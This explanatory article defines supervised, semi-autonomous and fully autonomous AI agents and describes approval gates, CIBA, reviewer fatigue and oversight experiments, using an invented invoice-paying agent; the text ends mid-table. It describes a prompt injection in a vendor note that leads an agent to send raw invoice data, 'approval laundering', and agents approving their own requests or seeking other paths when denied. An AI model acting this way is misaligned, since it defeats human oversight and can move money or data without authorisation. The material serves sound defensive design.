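# Levels of AI agent autonomy and the controls each level requires

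## What supervised, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous mean

Levels of autonomy sort AI agents by how much they may do before a person has to agree. An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions, such as editing a file, booking a meeting or paying a bill, and carries them out through other programs, called tools. A supervised agent stops for a person's approval before every change it makes, a semi-autonomous agent stops only before certain kinds of action, and a fully autonomous agent never stops for approval. Whoever sets up an agent needs to know which level applies, because a person's approval is a safeguard, and other controls have to make up for it when it is removed.

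The terms have no settled meaning across the industry, and many organisations may not use any. In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, Reavis (2026) estimated that most organisations that use agents have no formal classification of autonomy and decide case by case. Reavis is chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. He based his estimate on conversations with practitioners and on surveys he does not name, so it is only an informed impression.

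### Agents, tool calls and access

Researchers do not agree on what counts as an agent either. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare the definitions of two leading developers. OpenAI emphasizes completing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic emphasizes a model that directs its own process and use of tools. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, count any compound software system that contains an AI model and acts in some environment. The ability to act is what matters for control, because a chatbot that can mislead its user can also empty the user's bank account if it has access to it.

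A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it writes a request, known as a tool call, in a fixed format that names a tool and gives the details the tool needs. A call to a payment tool, for instance, might give a supplier, an account number and an amount. An ordinary program around the model reads the request, sends it to the other system, such as a bank, and returns the result to the model, which then picks its next step. Because the program does the sending, an organisation can put an approval gate between the model's choice of an action and the action itself. At an approval gate, software holds the action until a person allows or refuses it.

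Identity and access management (IAM) systems determine whether the bank's system accepts the request. They establish who or what is acting and decide what it may reach. An identity is the account that represents a person or program to a system. Authentication checks that the requester really holds that identity, and authorisation determines what the identity may do. After a successful check, a system often issues an access token, a credential that proves what its holder may do and accompanies each later request. The token is usually valid for a limited time. Least privilege is the rule that an identity gets only the access its task needs. For example, an agent that pays invoices should be able to read supplier records but not salary files.

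Authorisation, which is easily confused with approval, is standing permission to make payments within set limits. Once a payment system has authorised an agent's account, it accepts any payment within those limits, however many the agent has already made that day. Approval covers a single payment at the time it is made, to a particular supplier for a particular amount. An agent can be fully authorised to pay and still need a clerk to approve each payment before any money is sent.

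### Which actions wait for a person?

The level of an agent follows from the answer to that one question.

- A supervised agent is an agent whose every action with an effect waits for a person's approval.
- A semi-autonomous agent takes some kinds of action alone and must wait for approval of the others.
- A fully autonomous agent acts without approval of any single action, within limits that people have set beforehand, while people can watch it and stop it.

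An action has an effect when it changes something outside the agent, for example by moving money, updating a record or sending a message. Looking up a purchase order normally changes nothing, so a supervised agent may look things up freely while it prepares a proposal.

In this invented example, a company uses an agent to pay supplier invoices. The agent handles 400 invoices in an eight-hour day, or 50 an hour, worth 800,000 euros in total. Of these, 360 are under 5,000 euros and average 1,000 euros, for a total of 360,000 euros. The other 40 average 11,000 euros, for a total of 440,000 euros, so 10 per cent of the invoices account for 55 per cent of the money. For each invoice, the agent reads the document, looks up the purchase order and the supplier's record, and submits a payment, which is the only step that has an effect.

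The company could run this agent at any of the three levels. In the semi-autonomous version below, the gate holds every payment of 5,000 euros or more.

| Level (invented figures, per day) | Payments that wait | Value that waits | Payments the agent makes alone | Value it pays alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 400 | €800,000 | 0 | €0 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 | €440,000 | 360 | €360,000 |
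| Fully autonomous | 0 | €0 | 400 | €800,000 |

At the supervised level, the agent fills in each payment and waits while a clerk reviews the supplier, amount and invoice, then approves or refuses it. The semi-autonomous agent waits for approval on the 40 large invoices and pays the rest without asking. The fully autonomous agent pays all 400 without approval. It might be limited to suppliers already on file and a fixed daily total, and a finance manager can monitor the payments as they go out and halt the agent. The AI model and its tools are the same in every row of the table.

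Limits can blur the line between semi-autonomy and full autonomy, because the level depends on what happens when the agent reaches one. Suppose an invoice exceeds a fully autonomous agent's cap. If the software refuses the payment and a clerk later pays the invoice by hand, the agent has not waited for anybody and remains fully autonomous. If the software holds the payment and releases it when the clerk agrees, that is an approval gate, and the agent is semi-autonomous. Because a person can let the agent exceed the cap in the second set-up, someone has to be available to decide, and the control depends partly on the quality of their decisions.

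### Autonomy, capability and reach

Feng and colleagues distinguish an agent's autonomy from its capability and its access to systems, which people often confuse. They define autonomy as how far the developer has designed the agent to operate without its user's involvement, and capability as how well the agent performs. An agent that must consult its user before each action has little autonomy, even if it is very capable. A mediocre agent can still run alone on a simple task with clear bounds.

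They call the remaining property agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and illustrate it by the tools an agent has. An agent that can call only a calculator has little agency, but it has a great deal of autonomy if it runs all day in the background, working through large volumes of sums unsupervised. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has a lot of agency but little autonomy. "Reach" is a plainer word for the part of agency that an administrator can control, which is the tools an agent has and the systems those tools give it access to.

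In the invented company, capability, reach and autonomy can each change while the other two stay the same. Replacing the AI model with a better one raises capability. Adding a tool that changes suppliers' bank details extends reach, but a supervised agent with that tool is still supervised as long as those changes also wait for approval. Removing the approval gate raises autonomy. The distinction is useful because each change calls for a different decision, often by a different person. A software update may improve the model overnight, but the agent keeps its approval gate unless somebody removes it or leaves a way around it.

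Lassiter and Bent instead treat autonomy as a capacity, an agent's ability to operate without external guidance, which tests can measure. By that definition, improving the model is enough to make an agent more autonomous. Feng and colleagues come close to the same definition when they propose a way to measure autonomy. They would run an agent on a set of tasks with no help, then with increasing help from a user, and assign its level according to the least user involvement at which it passes. An incompetent invoice agent with no gate would fail the unaided round and get a low level, even though nothing in its design makes it wait for anyone. The procedure is useful for finding out how much help an agent needs, but the agent's freedom depends on its gates and settings, which an inspector can check without running any tasks.

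A weapon can also fit two different levels without any change in its abilities, depending on how its owner runs it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which can carry out an entire mission by themselves. Anduril has marketed them with an operator who watches and can intervene, but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, the operator in practice makes the final decision on each target.

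The article also notes that some weapons able to operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous through doctrine and policy alone. That is a weak basis for classifying AI agents. A written rule that a clerk must approve large payments does not stop a payment if the software will send it without approval. Reavis gives the example of a policy that confines an agent to development systems, which means little if the agent has access to the live systems and no mechanism stops it from using them. An instruction to ask first is similarly weak, because it works only if the model follows it. An agent's level should depend on which actions the software actually holds until someone approves them.

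### How the levels map onto published scales

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role, and illustrate each with a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An operator plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search queries or summarises a report on demand. A collaborator divides the work with the agent, and can edit its output or take over at any time. A consultant gives preferences and direction when asked, while the agent plans and carries out the work; the user can pause it and request changes but may be unable to take control directly. An approver hears from the agent only when it cannot continue alone, for instance when it needs a password or a sign-off on a consequential action. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

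Amazon Web Services' *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* defines four scopes for choosing security controls and illustrates each with a scheduling example. In Scope 1, "No Agency", the system searches calendars and recommends a time but cannot book anything. In Scope 2, "Prescribed Agency", it prepares the invitations, and a person approves them before it sends them. In Scope 3, "Supervised Agency", a person asks for a meeting and the agent sends the invitations without further review. In Scope 4, "Full Agency", the agent notices in the meeting notes that the participants agreed to meet again and arranges the meeting without being asked.

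Reavis proposes six levels, modelled on the car industry's scale for automated driving. At Level 0, the system only informs. It needs approval for each action at Level 1, and for a plan or batch of actions at Level 2. At Level 3, it acts independently within set boundaries and escalates everything outside them. At Level 4, it has broad autonomy under monitoring, and at Level 5 it sets its own goals. Reavis presents the scale as a draft for discussion and does not consider Level 5 fit for business use today.

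| Level | Feng and colleagues | AWS | Reavis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No actions with an effect | No separate level | Scope 1 | Level 0 |
| Supervised | Operator, in part | Scope 2 | Level 1 |
| Semi-autonomous | Approver; collaborator and consultant only loosely | No scope | Level 3 |
| Fully autonomous | Observer | Scopes 3 and 4 | Level 4 |

The empty cell is the most awkward result for anyone who uses the AWS matrix, because no scope fits an agent that pays small invoices alone and waits for approval of large ones. In Scope 2 a person must approve all changes, and in Scope 3 the agent needs no further approval once it has started. Yet a spending limit is a very natural way to set up an agent that handles money. Reavis's example for Level 3 is an agent that may approve expenses up to 1,000 dollars and must refer larger ones to a person. An organisation that has adopted the AWS scopes could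 make this work by applying Scope 2 controls to large payments and Scope 3 controls to small ones, but it would have to choose this deliberately, because the matrix doesn't classify the agent as a whole.

The five user roles also fit poorly because they depend on who plans and leads the work as much as on which actions need permission. The supervised invoice agent plans its own day, finds its own documents and asks the clerk only for a yes or no, which makes the clerk an approver, one step below the top of the scale. But the agent also fits Feng and colleagues' description of low autonomy, because it has to consult its user before each action. Similarly, an agent whose user is a consultant asks for advice on its plan, but may then take every individual action without waiting. The roles are useful for designing how a person and an agent work together, but they are a less reliable guide to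 what the agent can do when that person is absent.

The scales differ on what full autonomy includes. Feng and colleagues describe an observer's agent that makes all its decisions alone and looks for a way around any obstacle. Their definition includes no limits, although they suggest that a closed environment may justify such an agent. The fully autonomous agent as defined above works within limits from the start, which puts it closer to Reavis's Level 4 and to AWS's requirement that even a Scope 4 agent stay within its designed purpose. AWS also separates agents by who starts the work. If a clerk launches the invoice agent each morning, it falls under Scope 3, and if it starts itself whenever an invoice arrives, it falls under Scope 4. The same 400 payments go out unapproved in either case, but the distinction is useful because an agent that starts itself can go wrong when nobody expects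 it to be running.

Reavis asks whether three levels might be enough, and whether one system should be able to have different levels for different actions. If the levels are defined by which actions wait for approval, three can cover such a system, because "semi-autonomous" means that some actions wait and others don't. But this makes the middle level very wide. It includes both an agent that waits for approval of 399 payments out of 400 and one that waits for approval of a single payment, so calling an agent "semi-autonomous" tells the reader little without a list of the actions that wait.

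### The changing meaning of "supervised"

"Supervised" is the most likely of the three terms to mislead, because several organizations use it for systems that act without waiting for human approval.

U.S. weapons policy is the clearest example. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one that may engage only the targets an operator has selected. An autonomous system can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it. An operator-supervised autonomous system is a type of autonomous system in which the operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Because supervision here means the power to interrupt, the supervised system is more autonomous than the semi-autonomous one, whereas a supervised AI agent, as defined above, is less autonomous than a semi-autonomous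 one.

The Department's review rules follow its ordering. Autonomous weapons generally need a special review by senior officials before development and again before fielding, while purely semi-autonomous weapons do not. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons from that review for certain defensive uses against equipment, such as intercepting a sudden attack on a manned base. It also exempts any autonomous weapon, operator-supervised or not, when it applies non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The directive covers only weapons and excludes cyber capabilities, so it does not apply to an invoice agent, although its terms are also used for systems that are not weapons. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026), President Trump ordered the Department to update the directive by early September 2026, so the wording may have changed, and readers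 who rely on the 2023 definitions should check for a later version.

AWS uses "supervised" in much the same way as the Pentagon. Its "Supervised Agency" covers agents that a person starts and that then act without approval of each step, under monitoring and with a means of shutting them off. A buyer who takes "supervised" in a supplier's document to mean that a clerk approves each payment could end up with an agent that belongs in the fully autonomous row of the invoice table. The buyer can avoid this mistake by finding out what happens to an action if the person does nothing. If the action stays on hold, the agent is supervised with respect to that action, but if it goes ahead, the person is a monitor.

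Reavis also uses the word for an agent that carries out a plan or a batch after a person approves it. Such an agent can be supervised or fully autonomous, depending on what the person has seen. If the clerk approves a list of 400 payments, each with its supplier, account and amount, and the agent then sends exactly those, it is supervised because every payment has waited for approval. If the clerk instead approves a plan to pay today's valid invoices, the agent is fully autonomous for the day, because it decides which invoices are valid and nobody reviews the individual payments first.

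The Pentagon draws a comparable line for semi-autonomous weapons. An operator may select a specific group of targets, such as one formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as a model of tank. Just Security describes a case the rule leaves open, in which drones are sent to attack a formation seen 20 minutes earlier and the tanks have scattered by the time they arrive. It is then doubtful whether the original selection still covers the individual tanks. Approval of a batch of payments can become outdated in a similar way. If a supplier sends a corrected invoice after the clerk has approved the batch and the agent changes the amount, the approval covers only the old payment. For the agent to remain supervised, the clerk must approve the new payment before it is made.

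### Hard cases

If a clerk starts an invoice agent at nine and nobody looks at the payments until the end of the month, the agent is fully autonomous, because no payment waits for a person's approval. The company might still describe the process as under human control, since a person started it. The agent may also be badly set up. Full autonomy as defined above comes with limits and with people who can watch the agent and stop it, and an off-switch is of little use if nobody is watching for problems. An assessor should record the level of autonomy, which depends on what waits for approval, separately from any missing safeguards, which are defects at that level. Otherwise a company could avoid the fully autonomous label, and the duties that go with it, by leaving the safeguards out.

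A setting can also remove the approval step. Suppose the supervised agent's approval window has an "always allow" button, and the clerk clicks it on an invoice for 900 euros. If the software applies that choice only to payments to the same supplier, those payments no longer wait for approval but all others do, and the agent has become semi-autonomous. If it applies the choice to the whole payment tool, every later payment goes out unseen, whatever its size, and the agent has become fully autonomous without anyone having set limits for it. The approval window is still part of the product, and the manual may still describe an agent that asks first, so an assessor should determine the level from the settings in force on the day of the assessment. A clerk who clicks "allow" 400 times without reading provides little oversight, but the agent remains supervised because each payment still waits for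 approval.

Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, so an agent that waits for another agent's sign-off can still have an approver. If autonomy is instead judged by which actions wait for a person, the invoice agent and the agent that checks it form one fully autonomous system, because none of its payments wait for a person. A checking agent may well catch errors, but it can't be held to account as a clerk could, and it may share the weaknesses of the agent it checks, especially if both run on the same model and read the same forged invoice.

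The variant in which the checking agent passes doubtful payments to a person is harder to classify. Some payments now wait for a person, which suggests semi-autonomy, but a model picks them case by case, so nobody can list beforehand which kinds will wait. Feng and colleagues list as an open problem that an agent may not reliably recognise which of its actions are consequential. It is safer to treat such a system as fully autonomous with an extra check, unless ordinary software also holds certain kinds of payment regardless of the checking agent's output.

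A read-only agent has no action of its own that could wait for approval, so its level depends on whether a person stands between its output and the first change that output causes. AWS and Reavis both put such systems lowest on their scales. Suppose the invoice agent loses its payment tool and produces a daily list of invoices it considers ready to pay. If a clerk checks the list and makes the payments, a person performs every act with an effect, and the agent is below the supervised level. If the clerk pays whatever is on the list, the agent is formally still below that level, but it is making the real decisions. If a script sends the listed payments each evening, the list has become a payment order and the arrangement is fully autonomous, whatever the agent's own permissions. Reading can also have effects, because a search on an outside website sends the search terms to whoever runs the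 site. If those terms contain a supplier's bank details, the agent has disclosed them without using any tool its owner would think of as writing.

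## Approving every action of a supervised agent

Software can block a supervised agent's payments until a person approves them, and ensure that the payment sent is the one the person saw. The person still has to notice any problem with the payment, and most recent evidence suggests that people don't do this well.

### How an approval gate works

Suppose the invoice agent reads a 4,200-euro invoice from a furniture supplier (an invented case, like all the figures for this company). The payment then goes through five steps.

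1. The agent proposes the payment by writing a tool call.
2. The gate stores the call and keeps it from the payment system. The agent can work on other invoices in the meantime.
3. The gate displays the stored call to a clerk, with the facts the clerk needs to judge it.
4. The clerk approves or refuses.
5. After an approval, the gate sends the stored call to the payment system once, and records who approved it and when.

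If the gate only signals the agent to proceed, and the agent then writes the call again, the second call may not match the approved one. The model could change the account number by mistake, or because it has since read a forged "correction" that appears to come from the supplier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites research on "approval laundering", in which the action a user approves differs from the one the system executes. In the paper's own design, the approval screen takes its details from a trusted record of the agent's calls, not from the agent's description of them, and the software checks again if any detail changes after the review. Each approval must also release only one payment, because an agent that retries after a network error could otherwise pay the same invoice twice.

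Approvals should expire because the facts behind them change. Overnight, a supplier may withdraw an approved invoice, or a colleague may pay it by hand. A request that nobody answers should also expire, and the gate should treat it as refused. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, recommends that the approval screen make clear that the agent pauses if nobody answers.

The clerk also has to answer requests through a channel the agent cannot use. An agent that operates a browser could click "approve" in a window on the same computer, and one that can send email from the clerk's mailbox could answer a request sent by email. An agent could do this without being malicious. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another path when someone denies a request.

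### Approval on a separate device: CIBA

*OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, or CIBA (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021), is a standard that predates today's agents. It lets a program ask for a person's consent, which the person gives on a separate device, often a smartphone. In one example, a shopper uses a phone to authorise a payment at the till.

At the invoice company, the gate would request the clerk's approval through the company's identity provider, the system that handles staff logins. The gate proves its identity to the provider and sends a request containing exactly one hint about whom to ask. The provider immediately returns a unique identifier for the request and contacts the clerk on her phone, where she logs in and consents or refuses. The gate can keep checking for the result ("poll"), wait for a notice and then collect it ("ping"), or have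 the provider deliver it directly ("push"). If the clerk consents, the result includes an access token. She never enters her credentials on the machine where the agent runs, so the agent cannot capture them there.

Two optional fields matter for approvals. The gate can use `requested_expiry` to ask for the request to expire after a given time. The `binding_message` is a short text meant to appear on both devices, so that the person can see that they belong to the same transaction. A clerk who approves an agent's payments may have only her phone to look at, and then the message has to make sense by itself. ConnectID (2026), an Australian digital identity scheme, requires the message in its version of the standard, as a readable statement of purpose, although its users consent to sharing identity details, not to payments.

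CIBA alone does not tie an approval to one payment. The core standard has no field for an amount or an account number, and it advises keeping the binding message short and in plain characters. An access token that permits "payments" could let its holder pay anybody until it expires. The standard allows others to add fields, and the OpenID Foundation has a CIBA profile for financial services, written with payments like the one at the till in mind. A company that uses only the core standard must itself tie each approval to one payment, for instance by keeping the token inside the gate and using it only to release the stored call. The gate should also write the message from that call, because if the model writes it, the clerk may read about a payment to the furniture supplier while the call contains someone else's account number.

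### What the approver must see

A clerk who sees only "Pay invoice 2231?" can't tell whether to approve it. She needs to know that approval will send money out of the company, and exactly how much. She needs the recipient's account number next to the one already on file, because a forged invoice often looks right in every other respect. To show where the request came from, the screen should include the invoice, the address that sent it and the purchase order it is supposed to match. She also needs to know whether anyone can undo the payment. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests showing this with a colour, from green for easily undone to red for irreversible. A bank transfer to an unknown account belongs near the red end.

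Many coding agents give users little information about the actions they approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 reports partly to users' review of the agent's actions. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a user who approves a short command that runs a script also authorises whatever code the script contains. A clerk who approves "submit payment file" without seeing the payments in it has the same problem.

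To measure how much the screen matters, Hossain and colleagues showed each of 80 volunteers 12 requests from an agent on one of four screens. Six requests were legitimate and six breached the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor summary totals only. A vendor's note contains a prompt injection (instructions hidden in material an agent reads), and the agent follows it. It copies the raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the breach is visible only in the file's history.

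| What the reviewer saw | Breaches approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The benefit of arranging them better is uncertain. With 20 people per screen, the adjusted difference between the last two rows was 7.9 percentage points, and the 95 per cent interval includes zero. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved about a quarter of the breaches and refused 14 per cent of the legitimate requests. At that refusal rate, a clerk would hold up 56 correct invoices a day. She would probably refuse fewer in practice, because half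 the requests in the experiment were bad and hardly any of hers are. For the same reason, she might also catch a smaller share of the bad ones.

### Who may approve

The approver should have the authority to make the payment herself. A trainee who may spend up to 500 euros should not be able to approve a payment of 11,000. The approver also should not be the person who ordered the goods or entered the supplier's bank details. This is the ordinary separation of duties in accounting, and the reason for it is the same when an agent makes the payment.

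The gate, not the agent, should choose the approver. In CIBA, the hint in the request determines whose phone receives it. An agent that fills in the hint could send every doubtful payment to the person in the department most likely to approve it, either by accident or by following instructions in a forged invoice.

### The reviewer's workload

If a clerk takes two minutes to compare an invoice with the purchase order and the supplier's record, checking 400 invoices a day takes 13 hours and 20 minutes. A single clerk working eight hours without a break would have 72 seconds for each invoice. Two clerks could do it, with 2 hours and 40 minutes left between them for breaks and for phoning suppliers about doubtful cases.

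Suppose that 1 per cent of the agent's proposed payments, or four a day, are wrong, and that they are of average size, 2,000 euros.

| Errors the reviewers catch (invented figures) | Wrong payments that go out per day | Per month of 20 working days | Value per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 | 16 | €1,600 |
| 50% | 2 | 40 | €4,000 |
| None | 4 | 80 | €8,000 |

The better reviewers prevent 24 more wrong payments a month than the worse ones, for the same wages. Yet, assuming that neither team refuses a correct payment, their approval rates are almost identical, at 99.2 per cent for the better team and 99.5 per cent for the worse. When errors are rare, careful and careless reviewers both have high approval rates, so the company has to measure the catch rate in some other way.

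### What people do when approval becomes routine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for oneself. The blog post *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) reports that in a 1999 flight-simulator experiment by Skitka and colleagues, people with an automated aid missed 41 per cent of the problems the aid failed to flag, while people without one missed 3 per cent. These figures are second-hand and come from another field, but the invoice clerk faces a similar difficulty. If the agent is right 99 times out of 100, she has good reason to expect the next payment to be right too.

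Research on programmers shows a similar drift in real work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the earliest and latest tenths of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent, while comments on the code fell by 22 per cent. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects declined over roughly the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. But the study had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code. If the code improved, approving more of it was sensible, and some of the decline in comments might have been too.

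A controlled experiment can avoid that problem by using an action known to be bad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

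Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, with none of their own files at risk. These limitations are less likely to explain the decline within sessions. That decline matters for the invoice company because a clerk who spends two minutes on each invoice reaches her fiftieth after an hour and 40 minutes.

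The share of bad actions that people stop differs widely between experiments. With the barest prompt, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45 per cent of the breaches, over three times the rate among Anthropic's testers. This is likely in part because every second request the volunteers saw was bad, while the testers saw only one bad request per session. The tasks and the people also differed, so the comparison is loose. An invoice clerk who sees one bad payment in 100 is closer to the testers' situation, so assuming that the clerk will stop 50 per cent of bad payments seems optimistic unless the rate has been measured.

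Besides fatigue, people can miss defects because they check the wrong things. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants overseeing coding agents ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. A clerk can make the same mistake by carefully checking the sums on an invoice when only the bank account is wrong. The participants' confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied a great deal. Better tools may not help with this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of displaying what an agent had done, and Hossain and colleagues report that a display that helped people find errors faster also raised their false confidence.

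### How users withdraw approval themselves

Many users turn approval prompts off when they are free to do so. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the company's models through its API. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with about 5 per cent for new users.

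Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures don't establish that the watching works. Users may interrupt only because they changed their minds, and the study does not compare how many harmful actions each group missed. The curves cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions did so within about five months. These heavy users may have been different from the start. The data also come from one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming, where a user can often undo a bad change. If an agent pays a fraudulent invoice, a clerk who interrupts it a minute later may not get the money back.

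The same study found that people were involved in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. However, Anthropic's own model classified the tool calls, and it had no access to any review that happened later in a customer's systems.

In the *YOLO* analysis, 80 of the 290 reports involved users who had switched to a mode that allows every action without asking. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure, so repeated approval doesn't necessarily mean they had come to trust the agent. If the clerks in the invoice company can turn off the approval step, at least one probably will when rushed on the last day of the month.

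### Does approval protect, or does it only move the blame?

According to the rubber-stamp blog post, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms in 2022 and concluded that such oversight mainly produces compliance on paper and shifts the blame for an accident to whoever clicked "confirm". Anthropic's February study argues more mildly that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that regulators should look at whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer fewer approval prompts, but its argument does not depend on that.

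Other experiments found that people stop many unwanted actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. Participants who approved every action individually blocked 59.6 per cent of these and still let 94.1 per cent of the necessary actions through. Without an approval step, all seven would have gone ahead. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had each participant do eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing an agent, on websites built to manipulate their users. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, oversight helped people avoid the manipulation but narrowed their attention and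 required more mental effort.

The same approval gate can both prevent errors and shift blame to the person approving. A clerk who catches half of the four daily errors prevents two wrong payments and approves the other two under her name. If she catches 13.6 per cent, she prevents about one every two days and approves the rest. Approval mostly shifts blame when the company gives her 20 seconds per invoice, hides the account number or complains whenever she refuses, because she is then responsible for errors she had no real chance of finding. An assessor can check for all three conditions.

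An approval gate also provides some protection that doesn't depend on anyone's attention. If the agent proposes hundreds of payments at three in the morning, no money leaves the bank until a clerk arrives to approve them, and even an inattentive clerk may question such a long queue.

### Which remedies work?

Yan's results don't support reducing the number of prompts as a cure for fatigue. In a second version of the experiment, a model approved eight harmless actions and left people to decide the other ten, which included all seven excesses. They blocked 53.9 per cent of the excesses, no better than the people who had faced all 18 prompts. In a third version, participants first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This cut the prompts to 10.9 on average, but participants blocked only about 40 per cent of the excesses. They had chosen "ask me" for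 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excesses they were asked about. Yan compares whole designs, so the reason for these results is unclear. Eighteen actions may also be too few for fatigue to develop, and a clerk with 400 to review might benefit more from fewer prompts.

The quickest way to reduce prompts is an "always allow" button. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes it as the most common method in commercial products and the worst for security over time, because each click permanently widens what the agent may do. Michael and Roesner (2026) report in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that the only alternative is often an automated reviewer over which users have little or no control. With either one, the agent is no longer supervised, and the company should make that decision openly.

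**Approving whole plans.** Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans and only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. People may read plans more carefully, but they may also reject a harmless plan because they wanted something else, and Anthropic does not report how many rejected plans were dangerous. The invoice agent would remain supervised only if its plan listed every payment. Such a list would let the clerk notice things that can't be seen in single prompts, such as two suppliers with the same bank account. But a list is also very easy to skim, and none of these experiments tested whether reviewers catch more errors in one.

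**Planted test cases.** The dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment was in effect a planted test. A company could plant false invoices in the same way to measure its clerks' catch rate, which it cannot learn from the approval records. The payment system must discard any test payment that a clerk approves. The tests should also resemble the errors that matter most, such as a changed account number, or clerks will learn to spot tests and little else. If a clerk catches 16 of 20 planted invoices, the 95 per cent confidence interval for her true rate runs from about 56 to 94 per cent, so one test a day for a month gives only a rough estimate. Anthropic's experiment was not designed to show whether such tests also make reviewers more alert.

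**Rotating reviewers.** Yu and colleagues recommend that no single person review too much of the agents' work, but they did not test this. The decline within sessions in Anthropic's experiment is a reason to keep review turns short. But reviewers may carry the habit of approving from one agent to the next. Among people who had reviewed code from more than one agent, Yu and colleagues found that approval rates rose by similar amounts for three of the four agents (9.8 percentage points for Copilot, 9.4 for Codex and 8.7 for Devin). A newcomer to the invoice desk also doesn't know the suppliers and may miss an oddity that an experienced clerk would notice.

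Yu and colleagues also suggest checking again whenever one reviewer approves a long series of actions without a refusal. This could work for code, where reviewers in their study approved fewer than half of the submissions. With invoices it would mostly produce false alarms, because if 1 per cent of invoices are wrong, even a perfect reviewer approves an average of 99 payments between refusals. The time a reviewer spends on each payment is more informative, since a clerk who approves one in three seconds has not compared two account numbers.

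## Deciding which actions of a semi-autonomous agent need approval

A semi-autonomous agent sends its reviewers fewer requests, so they have more time for each one. But Yan's experiment suggests that fewer requests alone won't make people more alert, so it matters a lot which actions are held for approval.

### Listing and rating the actions

The list of actions should start from what the agent's tools can technically do, not from the agent's job description. A tool called "supplier records" may let the agent read an address, correct a phone number, replace a bank account or delete the whole record. Each of these actions needs a separate entry because their consequences differ widely. For each one, the designer assesses how easily someone could undo it, how much harm one mistake could do, how sensitive the data is, and whether it affects anyone outside the company.

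Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorises it. For example, a clerk's approval does not make a bank transfer easier to recall. The paper distinguishes changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts and pending records, from those that are hard to undo, such as final submissions and payments. A company can sometimes use this distinction to make an action safer, for instance by giving the agent a tool that can prepare payments but not send them.

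The designer then decides whether the agent may take the action alone, must wait for approval or cannot take it at all. The worst rating should determine the decision, because an average can hide a serious risk. For example, emailing the supplier list to the wrong address moves no money, but nobody can recall the email. An invented example for the invoice agent follows.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | What a mistake could do | Decision |
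|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a purchase order | Nothing to undo | Little, if the data stays inside | Let it run |
| Save a draft payment | Yes | Little | Let it run |
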